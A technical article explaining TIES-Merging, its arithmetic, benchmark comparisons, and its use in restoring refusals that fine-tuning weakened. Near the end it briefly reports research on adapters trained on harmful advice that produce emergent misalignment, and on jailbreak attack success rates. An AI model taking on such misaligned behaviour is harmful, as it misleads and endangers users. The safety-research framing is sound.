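# TIES-Merging: combining fine-tuned models by resolving sign conflicts

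## How TIES-Merging combines fine-tuned models

TIES-Merging combines several fine-tuned copies of one neural network into a single network without further training. Prateek Yadav, Derek Tam, Leshem Choshen, Colin Raffel and Mohit Bansal introduced it in the paper *TIES-Merging* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. The name stands for "TrIm, Elect Sign & Merge", the method's three steps. It is a form of model merging, a family of techniques that operate directly on a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

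### Fine-tuning, averaging and task vectors

Developers usually fine-tune an existing language model for each job rather than train a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large body of general data and continuing its training on a narrower dataset, such as legal questions or Python programs. Two models fine-tuned from the same starting model (often called the base model) have identical shapes, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

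The simplest merge is an average. Linear merging takes a weighted average of the models, one weight at a time. With equal shares for n models whose weights are θ₁ to θₙ, the result is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\theta_t$$

Combining the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually does not produce a working network. This is partly because the neurons inside a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so the same skill may sit in different places in the two sets of weights. *Model Merging*, a conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, reviews the evidence that shared training removes this obstacle. When separate runs begin with the same period of training, they settle into one region of weight space, and the error stays low along the straight line between them. The methods below therefore all require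 a shared starting model.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, moved attention from the weights to the changes in the weights. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the starting model's weights θ₀, one number per weight:

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$$

Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a scaling factor λ (lambda), and adds the result to the starting model:

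$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{n}\tau_t$$

Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing candidate values on held-out data. Setting λ = 1/n gives the plain average, since θ₀ plus the mean of the differences from θ₀ is the mean of the models. Setting λ = 1 adds the full sum of the differences to θ₀. One can also subtract a task vector. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

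### Why people merge models

People usually merge models to pool their skills. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) point out that one merged model costs less to store and run than a collection of specialists, and that groups can build their parts independently and combine them later. According to the documentation of Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a widely used merging toolkit that includes TIES, merging can also transfer a capability without access to the data behind it. Merging takes only a few operations per weight, and mergekit can run on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

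A second reason to merge models is to restore alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning can weaken the effect of that training, and merging the weakened model with an aligned one may restore some of it. Researchers measure the outcome by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) cites earlier work in which merging reduced the forgetting that fine-tuning causes, and other work in which weight averaging made models harder to jailbreak, or persuade to answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

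Many of the models that people merge are LoRA adapters. A LoRA adapter is a small low-rank weight update that developers train in place of the full weights. For a weight matrix W₀, training leaves W₀ fixed and learns two thin matrices B and A, and the adapted layer uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where r, the rank, is a small number and α is a fixed constant. The task vector for that layer is the second term.

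### Two kinds of interference

Adding task vectors works less well as their number grows. Ilharco and colleagues merged image classifiers and compared each merged model's accuracy with that of the separate fine-tuned models. Merging two models kept 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average, while the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

Yadav, Tam and their co-authors traced such losses to two kinds of interference between task vectors. The first comes from redundant changes. Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little, and most of those changes do nothing useful. Suppose one model has raised a weight by 0.6 because its task depends on it, and four other models have barely changed that weight. The average change is about 0.12, so the first model loses most of its adjustment. The second kind is a sign conflict, in which one task vector raises a weight and another lowers it. Changes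 of +0.6 and −0.5 average to +0.05, which helps neither task.

In their conference poster *Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues compare averaging to a vote on each weight. Some models vote to raise the weight, some vote to lower it, and some in effect abstain, but a plain average counts an abstention as a vote for zero. Opposing votes and abstentions are both forms of interference that pull the result towards no change.

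Two observations led to TIES-Merging. Yadav, Tam and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of the entries in each task vector and set the rest to zero. Each model still performed about as well on its own task, so most entries are dispensable, at least when a model is used alone. They also found that sign conflicts become more common as more models are merged.

The second finding follows almost from arithmetic alone. If the signs were independent coin flips, all n task vectors would agree on a given weight with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is one half for two models and one in 128 for eight. Real task vectors vary in how closely they match this. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compared two LoRA fine-tunes of an 8-billion-parameter language model, trained on easier and harder tasks from the same benchmark, and found that their signs agreed no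 more often than chance. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) found 88% agreement among the large entries for specialists built on a small decision model. Some of that agreement probably arises because the paper measured each specialist's change from one particular fine-tune, and subtracting the same noisy vector from every model shifts all the differences in the same direction.

### Trim, elect, merge

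The procedure starts from the task vectors τ₁ to τₙ.

Trimming keeps the k percent of each task vector's entries that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. The trimmed vector is written τ̂ₜ. Implementations differ in which entries they rank together. Khan and colleagues rank the entries within each weight matrix, and Hitit and colleagues within each layer, whereas the code on the FusionBench software library's page *Ties Merging* ranks all the network's entries together. With this last method, every entry in a layer that fine-tuning barely changed can be set to zero.

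Sign election then chooses, for each weight p, the sign with the larger total magnitude across the trimmed task vectors. Adding up the positive entries, adding up the negative ones and comparing the two totals amounts to taking the sign of the overall sum:

$$\gamma_p = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n}\hat\tau_{t,p}\right)$$

The last step is the disjoint mean, the average of only those nonzero entries that have the elected sign. If 𝒜ₚ is the set of models whose trimmed entry at p has sign γₚ, then

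$$m_p = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_p|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{A}_p}\hat\tau_{t,p}$$

and mₚ = 0 where no entry survives. Zeros never match an elected sign, so a model that abstains no longer dilutes the others. The merged task vector m then goes back onto the starting model with a scaling factor, as in task arithmetic:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda m$$

The user has to choose two numbers, k and λ. With validation data, the user can search for good values. When there is none, Yadav, Tam and colleagues recommend k = 20 and λ = 1 as defaults.

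### A worked example

Take three task vectors over six weights and keep the top three entries of each, so k = 50 in this toy case.

| | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 | w5 | w6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A, trimmed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| B, trimmed | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
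| C, trimmed | −0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sum of trimmed entries | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | none | + | + |
| TIES (disjoint mean) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Plain average of A, B, C | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 |

The second weight shows how TIES handles redundancy. Only B changed this weight much, and TIES keeps B's full 0.7, while the plain average reduces it to 0.23. At the third weight, A and C agree, so TIES averages them. At the fifth, the three entries sum to zero before trimming (−0.6 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 0), and TIES elects C's positive sign only because trimming has removed B's −0.2.

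One model raised the first weight by 0.9, while B and C lowered it by a total of 0.7. TIES-Merging chooses the direction of the change by total magnitude, not by the number of models, so the merged model raises the weight. It discards the changes from B and C, so they do not reduce the 0.9.

The sign could instead be chosen by counting how many models have each sign. The software company Hugging Face offers both rules in its adapter library PEFT. The library's *Model merge* documentation calls the rule based on magnitude "total", which is the default, and the one that counts signs "frequency". Under "frequency", the first weight would be −0.35, the mean of −0.4 and −0.3. Hugging Face's announcement, *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, reports that "frequency" did better in many of the developers' trials with adapters. This remark is informal and has no published scores behind it, but it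 suggests that one could reasonably choose a rule other than magnitude.

Electing signs by magnitude also lets larger task vectors decide more of the signs, whether or not their changes matter more, so the result depends on how aggressively each developer trained. Suppose B's fine-tuning had used a higher learning rate and every entry of B were twice as large. Trimming would keep the same three entries, since it only ranks entries within a vector. But at the first weight, −0.8 and −0.3 would now outweigh 0.9, so the elected sign would be negative and the merged change would go from +0.9 to −0.55.

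### Why λ = 1

In task arithmetic, the sum grows as models join the merge, so λ has to shrink to compensate, and 1/n is the natural reference point. In TIES, the disjoint mean already divides by the number of contributors. Each entry of m lies between the smallest and largest changes averaged into it, so at λ = 1 no weight moves further than it did in the fine-tuned model that changed it most. Setting λ = 1 in TIES is therefore comparable to setting λ = 1/n in task arithmetic, and the two give the same result at any weight where all n entries survive trimming and agree in sign.

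As Khan and colleagues note, the disjoint mean divides only by the number of vectors that agree, so TIES at λ = 1 makes a much larger change than a plain average does. In the worked example, the TIES vector has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of about 1.55, compared with 0.54 for the plain average and 1.20 for A, the longest of the three inputs. The full sum, which is task arithmetic at λ = 1, has a length of 1.61. A difference in results between TIES at λ = 1 and a plain average may therefore come from the size of the change rather than from the sign election.

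Some versions of TIES use a different formula. FusionBench adds the agreeing entries by default instead of averaging them. Its documentation reports the best average performance on image and text models near λ = 0.3, which is about where one would expect a sum over several models to peak. Hitit and colleagues give a version that divides by the total number of models, n, regardless of how many agree, and they set λ to 0.1. As printed, their formula shrinks a change made by only one of two equally weighted models to a twentieth of its original size. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it was used with.

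### Applying TIES to adapters

A LoRA adapter stores the matrices B and A rather than their product, so TIES can be applied to either the separate matrices or the product. PEFT's plain version of TIES trims and elects signs in the two small matrices separately. A second version multiplies them first, merges the products, and then uses a singular value decomposition (a standard way of approximating a matrix by one of lower rank) to convert the result back to adapter form. This version takes more memory and, by Hugging Face's estimate for image-generation adapters, about a minute and a half.

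Merging the factors A and B separately is harder to justify than merging their products. Flipping the sign of one column of B and the matching row of A leaves BA unchanged, so the factors' signs are partly arbitrary, and two adapters that make the same change to the network can appear to conflict in every entry. Merging the factors separately also creates cross terms. The product of an averaged B and an averaged A contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, combinations that neither adapter learned. Only merging the products applies TIES to task vectors as defined above.

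### One task vector, and two

Most of the experiments with safety merge very few models, and the algorithm simplifies a good deal when n is small.

With one task vector there is nothing to elect. The sum at each weight is the single surviving entry, the elected sign is that entry's own sign, and the disjoint mean returns the entry unchanged. The merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\hat\tau_1$$

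so TIES is only trimming and scaling. With k = 100 and λ = 1 even that drops out and the result is the fine-tuned model itself. The same thing happens when somebody merges a fine-tuned model with its own starting model. The starting model's task vector is all zeros, so it never takes part in an election and never enters a mean. A plain average of those two models would halve every change. TIES at the default settings leaves the largest fifth of the changes at full size and deletes the rest.

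With two task vectors, let a and b be the trimmed entries at some weight. If one of them is zero, the other passes through whole, and if they share a sign the result is their mean. If they have opposite signs, a + b takes the sign of whichever is larger in absolute value, only that entry belongs to 𝒜ₚ, and the mean of one number is that number. The larger change wins every conflict outright. An entry of 0.51 against −0.50 gives 0.51, and shrinking the first to 0.49 gives −0.50. (An exact tie elects no sign, and under the formula the weight stays at its starting value.)

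McClendon states this rule for the two-model case, and *SimMerge* (2026) uses a simplified version of it. That version replaces the k percent cutoff with a fixed threshold, and it still averages two entries that agree in sign when only one is large. With equal shares, it merges 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5, whereas the original would normally trim the 0.1 and keep 0.9.

The signs of McClendon's two models agreed only at chance level, so about half of the weights that both trimmed vectors changed had conflicting signs. McClendon calls the selection in these cases arbitrary, which seems a fair description of the rule. Within one task vector, the size of a change is a plausible sign of its importance, and the 20% result supports this. Between vectors from different training runs, size also reflects learning rates and the length of training. When one vector carries the refusal training and the other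 a new skill, the rule resolves each conflict by keeping the larger change at full strength and discarding the other, regardless of which matters more.

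## What the tests of capability found

The 2023 paper that introduced TIES-Merging, by Yadav, Tam and colleagues, tested it in five settings, all small by current standards. Two settings used the language models T5-base and T5-large, with seven fine-tuned copies of each for tasks such as question answering and paraphrase detection. Two used the image classifiers ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, with eight fine-tuned copies of each for tasks such as recognising traffic signs and house numbers. The fifth merged eleven (IA)³ adapters for the 3-billion-parameter language model T0-3B. An (IA)³ adapter is a set of learned vectors that rescale a model's internal activations without changing its weights.

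The experiments compared TIES with averaging, task arithmetic and two methods that need data. Fisher merging counts a weight more heavily in the average if it seems important to its model's task. RegMean chooses merged weights that keep each layer's outputs close to those of the separate models. The first table gives average scores in percent for merges whose settings, such as λ, were chosen using validation data (held-out examples).

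| Starting model | Separate fine-tuned models | One model trained on all tasks | Fisher merging | RegMean | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B with (IA)³ | 71.4 | 73.1 | 62.2 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| T5-base | 82.8 | 83.6 | 68.9 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-large | 88.8 | 88.1 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

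With validation data, TIES scored highest of the merging methods tested in every setting, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. On T5-large, it scored 76.9, compared with 73.3 for task arithmetic. On ViT-B/32, it scored 73.6, compared with 70.1.

Without validation data, TIES ran at its defaults and task arithmetic at λ = 0.4, the value its inventors recommend. (The second table leaves out the adapters because the team had chosen the TIES defaults on them.)

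| Starting model | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 65.9 | 73.2 | 69.7 |
| T5-large | 59.6 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 65.8 | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 79.6 | 83.3 | 86.0 |

TIES led task arithmetic by 12 points on ViT-B/32, but much of that lead came from a poor λ for task arithmetic, which scored below plain averaging until tuning λ raised its score to 70.1. In a separate sweep on T5 models, the two methods' best scores were about equal, but TIES was much less sensitive to λ. It scored between 68% and 75% across the values tried, while task arithmetic scored between 55% and 75%.

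Without validation data, TIES scored 69.7 on T5-base, while task arithmetic scored 73.2. The paper's appendix lists 73.9 for task arithmetic instead, which matches the average of the seven task scores there. If the appendix is right, untuned task arithmetic did as well on T5-base as tuned TIES.

Every merge scored well below a model trained on all the tasks together. Tuned TIES trailed that model by margins ranging from 6.7 points for the adapters to 15.3 for ViT-B/32. Some tasks also had large losses that the averages don't show. On WikiQA, a question-answering task, the tuned TIES merge of T5-large models scored 64.9, compared with 96.0 for the specialist and 71.0 for the starting model before any fine-tuning.

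TIES and task arithmetic both kept nearly all of the specialists' performance when merging two T5-large models. Both kept less as the number of models grew, and task arithmetic declined faster. The best λ for TIES was usually well above the default of 1, and reached 1.7 with all seven models.

The team also tested the merged T5 models on six tasks that none of the specialists had trained on. TIES averaged 40.4 on T5-large, against 36.0 for RegMean and 27.6 for the starting model. On five of the six tasks, every T5-large score is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions. If so, the lead over RegMean on those five tasks is eight questions out of 160. On T5-base, TIES beat the other merges with 35.3, but a specialist fine-tuned on the question-answering dataset QuaRTz scored higher without merging, at 37.4.

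### Do the signs matter most?

Yadav, Tam and colleagues argue that the signs of task vector entries are central to a good merge, and two of their experiments on the (IA)³ adapters support this. In one, they randomly reversed the signs of the large entries in each individual task vector and tested the model on its own task. Performance fell as they reversed more entries, and the eventual drop was catastrophic. Reversing the signs of the smallest 70% or 80% of entries made little difference.

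This experiment does not fully separate the effect of an entry's sign from that of its size. Reversing an entry of 0.6 moves the weight by 1.2, twice as far as deleting the entry would, while reversing an entry of 0.01 moves it by only 0.02. A comparison with deleting the same large entries would have shown how much of the damage came from the wrong direction.

The other experiment is more persuasive. The team trained one adapter on all eleven tasks and used the signs of its changes in place of the elected ones, while still taking the magnitudes from the separate adapters. The merged score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, above the separate adapters' 71.4 and close to the jointly trained adapter's 73.1.

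Taking the signs from a model trained on all the tasks at once is not a usable merging method. That training needs all the data and took about 24 hours on four graphics processors, and anyone who has done it already has the better model. The team therefore tried estimating the signs by training a joint adapter on only 32 examples per task. The merged model scored 67.7 when this training began from the average of the separate adapters, and 66.5, practically the same as ordinary TIES, when it began from scratch. So good signs would help a great deal, but neither the election nor the 32-example estimate finds most of them.

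In an ablation, the team removed one component at a time and scored each version on validation data. This test gives less support to the idea that the sign election drives the method's results.

| | T5-base | Loss | (IA)³ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TIES | 74.5 | | 70.7 | |
| No trimming | 73.0 | 1.5 | 70.6 | 0.1 |
| No sign election | 73.1 | 1.4 | 69.6 | 1.1 |
| No disjoint mean | 72.6 | 1.9 | 67.5 | 3.2 |
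| No tuned scaling (λ = 1) | 72.0 | 2.5 | 65.5 | 5.2 |

Without the election, the method averages all the surviving entries, whatever their sign, which lowers the scores in the two settings by 1.4 and 1.1 points. Without the disjoint mean, the average includes the trimmed zeros, which shrink the result and lower the scores by 1.9 and 3.2 points. Fixing λ at 1 lowers the scores most. The disjoint mean and λ both control how far the merged model moves from the starting model, so the size of the change mattered more than the election in these two settings. The 5.2-point loss from fixing λ at 1 is also hard to reconcile with the search that produced the default settings, in which values of λ near 1 did best on the same eleven adapters.

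The team also compared ten BERT language models that other people had fine-tuned for the same task, and found about as many sign conflicts among them as among models for different tasks. They suspect that a large network has many ways to learn one task, so separate runs push the same weights in different directions. If so, a sign conflict is weak evidence that two tasks conflict. *Souper-Model* (2025) argues that when only a few models are merged, a vote among them may not carry information about the right direction.

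### Larger language models

In 2024 Yadav, Vu and colleagues tested merging on much larger models. Two of them, Yadav and Bansal, had also worked on the original TIES paper. They used Google's PaLM-2 at four sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters, both as pretrained and after instruction tuning (training on many tasks phrased as instructions). They fine-tuned eight specialists from each of these eight starting models, then merged two, four, six or eight at a time. In their scoring, 1.00 means the merged model matches each specialist on that specialist's task.

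Larger and instruction-tuned models merged better, and the choice of method mattered less for them. With eight specialists built on the instruction-tuned 64-billion-parameter model, averaging, task arithmetic and TIES all scored 0.93. The team hypothesizes that large models have far more weights than their fine-tuning data requires, which leaves less interference for a careful method to remove.

The full results are worse for TIES than that summary suggests. On the specialists' own tasks, TIES equalled task arithmetic in five of the 32 combinations of starting model and number of specialists and scored lower in the other 27. With eight specialists from the 64-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, TIES scored 0.56, while task arithmetic and plain averaging both scored 0.67. For models without instruction tuning, the gap between TIES and task arithmetic grew with the number of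 specialists at every size. At 8 billion parameters, it was 0.01 with two specialists and 0.13 with eight. The T5 experiments of 2023 had shown the opposite trend, with TIES holding up better as more models were merged.

### Public checkpoints

In these experiments each team had trained its own specialists on separate tasks. Hitit and colleagues, in a study first released in November 2025 and revised in 2026, instead merged models that other people had put online. They used four open language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) and twelve public fine-tuned checkpoints of each. The checkpoints had little in common. Some were for mathematics, finance or a particular language, and others had their refusals removed. The team merged random subsets of two to ten checkpoints, with 15 subsets at each size, as well as all twelve, and scored every merged model on sixteen standard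 benchmarks.

Only a quarter of the checkpoints beat their starting model on these benchmarks, and the average checkpoint scored 1.11 points lower. Of the six merging methods, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the starting model. All of its merges of six or more checkpoints beat that model, and merging all twelve gained 1.02 points on average. TIES stayed close to the starting model throughout, with average gains between 0.11 and 0.18 points. On Qwen3 8B, its small gain became a loss of 0.08 points when all twelve were merged. With only two checkpoints, though, TIES beat the starting model 78% of the time, compared with 49% for task arithmetic.

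The settings explain part of this result. The team ran TIES with k = 10 and λ = 0.1 instead of the defaults of 20 and 1. Under their printed formula, a change that only one of twelve checkpoints made would shrink to 1/120 of its size. Even with the original disjoint mean, it would shrink to a tenth. A merge with these settings almost has to stay near the starting model.

But the team chose such a small λ because, when they merged all twelve checkpoints, accuracy under TIES fell steadily as λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9, whatever the value of k. The default λ would therefore have made TIES look worse in the largest merges. The small λ explains why TIES stayed near the starting model, but not why it failed to improve on that model. A larger λ might have helped in merges of two or four checkpoints, which the sweep did not cover.

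The choice of k may also have lowered TIES's accuracy. Accuracy was highest when k was either very low or very high, but the team ruled out the high values because TIES without trimming is nearly the same as task arithmetic, and they wanted to test what makes TIES different.

The team ran "task arithmetic" with a normalising option that divides the sum by the number of models. With λ = 1 that is a plain average, so the method that did best in this comparison was linear merging, the oldest one. When they turned the option off, accuracy fell quickly as λ grew. The team hypothesises that the checkpoints' task vectors point in nearly unrelated directions, so averaging cancels most of the change and leaves a small, safe step. On this account, TIES removes the small entries and the opposing ones, which would otherwise cancel out, and its step grows quickly with λ. This explanation fits the geometry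 of the method.

TIES may work better when the models specialize in clearly separate fields. In a smaller experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics models with three medical ones. With both TIES and task arithmetic, the six-model merge did about as well in each field as a merge of only that field's three models.

In November 2026, Khan and colleagues merged four specialists built on their small decision model. TIES with its default settings kept 64% of the specialists' gains, compared with 52% for averaging and 42% for the full sum, which also lowered general accuracy by 9 points. The uncertainty ranges for TIES (50–76%) and averaging (38–64%) overlap, so TIES may not be better than averaging. Training jointly on all the data beat every merge, with 116% and 120% of the gains in two runs.

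### Interference without signs

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied merges in which at least one task loses most of its performance. For each of eight language models, from T5-base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they fine-tuned one specialist on each of eight language-understanding tasks, then merged the eight specialists. The table shows the average percentage of a specialist's performance lost in the merge.

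| Starting model | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.3 | 17.6 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.7 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4 | 17.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19.0 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| T5-base | 29.0 | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| T5-large | 26.3 | 34.4 | 26.8 |
| T5-XL | 20.0 | 19.4 | 19.3 |

TIES lost fewer points than averaging on three of the eight models, but the difference was less than one point each time. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lost nearly ten points more than averaging. It did clearly beat task arithmetic on T5-large, one of the models from the 2023 paper.

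The losses varied widely across tasks. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaging and TIES each lost 85% of the specialist's score on WNLI, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, but about 2% or less on a test of judging sentiment. In the team's statistical tests, the task had a highly significant effect on the loss (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶), while the merging method had no significant effect (p = 0.575). The test of method probably understates its effect, because it compares the differences between methods with the huge spread between tasks. DARE, a method that deletes entries at random and enlarges the rest, lost 62.6% on Qwen2.5 7B, far more than any other method in the study.

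To find out what predicts the losses, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen specialists. The share of weights on which two task vectors disagreed in sign did not significantly predict the loss under TIES (p = 0.379). That measure includes tiny entries that TIES would trim, but a version weighted by size was not significant either (p = 0.170). The distance between the two models' hidden states, the vectors a network computes as it processes an input, did predict the loss (p = 0.006). The team compared hidden states from the last layer on the same few examples. With only 28 pairs, the test could have missed a modest effect of sign conflicts, as the team partly concedes.

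Geometry gives a reason to expect hidden states to matter. If two specialists' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, a merged model's hidden states cannot be closer than Δ/2 to both. Cao and colleagues prove a version of this bound for any number of models, regardless of how the merge handles signs. The bound limits how closely a merged model can match the specialists' hidden states, but a model with different hidden states may still give the right answers.

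*Model Merging: Foundations and Algorithms* (2026) notes that the field has no established formal definition of interference. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not To Interfere*, propose one based on what the models do. Choshen, who helped to develop TIES, is among them. They measure how far the merged model's predictions drift from each specialist's predictions on that specialist's own inputs:

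$$\xi(\theta_{\text{merged}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t}\left[D\big(f(x;\theta_t),\, f(x;\theta_{\text{merged}})\big)\right]$$

Here Pₜ is the distribution of inputs for task t, f gives a model's predicted probabilities, and D measures how much two sets of predictions differ. An earlier version of the paper, *Resolving Interference (RI)* (2026), describes the same idea as drift in the merged model's representations. Under this definition, a sign conflict counts as interference only if it changes the predictions, and two task vectors with identical signs can still interfere.

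In their main illustration, Ramesh and colleagues took a ViT-B/32 model fine-tuned to read house numbers and gradually added the task vectors of seven models fine-tuned on other image tasks. Its accuracy on house numbers fell from 97.6% to 41.0%. The final model included all eight task vectors at full strength, which is task arithmetic at λ = 1, a setting few people would choose for eight models. In the 2023 experiments on the same eight tasks, tuned task arithmetic scored 74.4% on house numbers and tuned TIES scored 83.1%. Adding other task vectors can therefore reduce accuracy, but a normal merge reduces it less than this test did.

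Ramesh and colleagues' remedy is to train each specialist a little more before merging, which keeps its predictions the same on its own task and pulls them back towards the starting model's on the other tasks. After the seven other specialists had this extra training, the house-number specialist scored 94.9% with their task vectors added at full strength. Ramesh and colleagues class TIES among the methods that edit the weights without controlling how each update affects other tasks. Their technique can be used before TIES or any other merge. Unlike TIES, it needs unlabelled examples from every task and a training run for every specialist.

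## Using merging to repair a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning an aligned model can weaken its refusals, even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained adapters for one pass over ordinary data from up to five fields, then averaged the refusal rate over seven benchmarks. Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before. Mathematics data lowered the rate by at most 5.6 points, while a general instruction dataset lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Training on code cut Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but barely changed Qwen3 4B's.

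*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on mathematics data also reduces safety substantially, though less than training on harmful data does. Training length may explain some of the difference between studies.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work that attributes the loss to alignment being mostly confined to the first few words of an answer and to a sparse set of weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that routes harmful requests to refusals, and that this explains why alignment breaks easily but can be recovered. If so, a small correction to the weights might be enough to restore it, and merging can make one with little compute. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists such repairs among merging's applications.

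### Merging with the model before fine-tuning

The simplest repair needs no new data. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, took a weighted average of the aligned model and its own fine-tuned copy:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

This method multiplies every change from fine-tuning by a fraction λ. The tests used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned separately for reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use. A classifier judged the models' answers to two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3, which started at 0.00 on AdvBench and 1.22 on HEx-PHI.

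| Fine-tuning task | AdvBench, tuned | AdvBench, merged | HEx-PHI, tuned | HEx-PHI, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 4.25 | 0.64 | 12.41 | 6.38 |
| Medical advice | 30.06 | 0.32 | 38.85 | 4.06 |
| Code | 2.25 | 0.71 | 11.67 | 4.27 |
| Tool use | 0.83 | 0.77 | 3.45 | 2.44 |

Merging lowered the AdvBench rate in eleven of the twelve pairs of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. It also raised the task score in nine. Nearly all the large safety gains were on Llama-3, because the other two models never exceeded 3% on AdvBench after fine-tuning. The tests used only direct requests, with no jailbreaks.

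Farn and colleagues also tried DARE and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. Both did about as well as linear merging except on the medical Llama-3, where they left the HEx-PHI rate at 23% to 24%. That gap may come from the choice of λ rather than the merging methods. The team chose each λ by task performance on validation data, without looking at safety, so the merged models may contain different proportions of the fine-tuned model.

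A related repair adds an alignment vector taken from another model. Seth and colleagues trained an aligned model on human preference data, subtracted its base model's weights, and added the difference to the damaged model by task arithmetic. Code training had lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, and the repair raised it to 68.0%. Mathematics training had lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 80.3% to 77.5%, and the repair raised it to 96.7%. Methods that retrain the model did better in the severe cases but needed much more compute. TIES is not among the 19 entries in the study's table of representative weight-editing repairs.

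### What TIES would do

Farn and colleagues did not test TIES either, but we can deduce its effect by hand from the algorithm's three steps. The arithmetic below is that deduction, not a published finding. The result depends on which model is the starting model.

Suppose first that the base model is the aligned model. With only one task vector, TIES at its default settings keeps the largest fifth of the fine-tuning changes and deletes the rest. This repairs the model only if the small changes caused the damage.

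*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) suggests that trimming often leaves harmful behavior in place. The paper tested adapters trained on bad medical or financial advice, which also cause misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Keeping only the largest 25% of the entries in a medical adapter for Qwen2.5-14B preserved 86% of the bad medical advice and 74% of the broader misalignment. Keeping a random 25% preserved neither. These adapters learned from harmful data, so the result may not carry over to models that lost refusals through harmless training.

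In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) used one trimmed vector to repair a model's reasoning rather than its safety. The model, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, is a language model that lost some skill on text-only tasks when it learned to handle images. They took the difference between it and the original language model, trimmed that difference, and used it to move the image model part of the way back. A weight of 0.1 recovered most of the lost language performance and improved results on three of five visual tasks. Their printed formula adds the difference, but their stated aim requires subtracting it. They describe the method as building on TIES, but it doesn't use sign election because there is only one vector.

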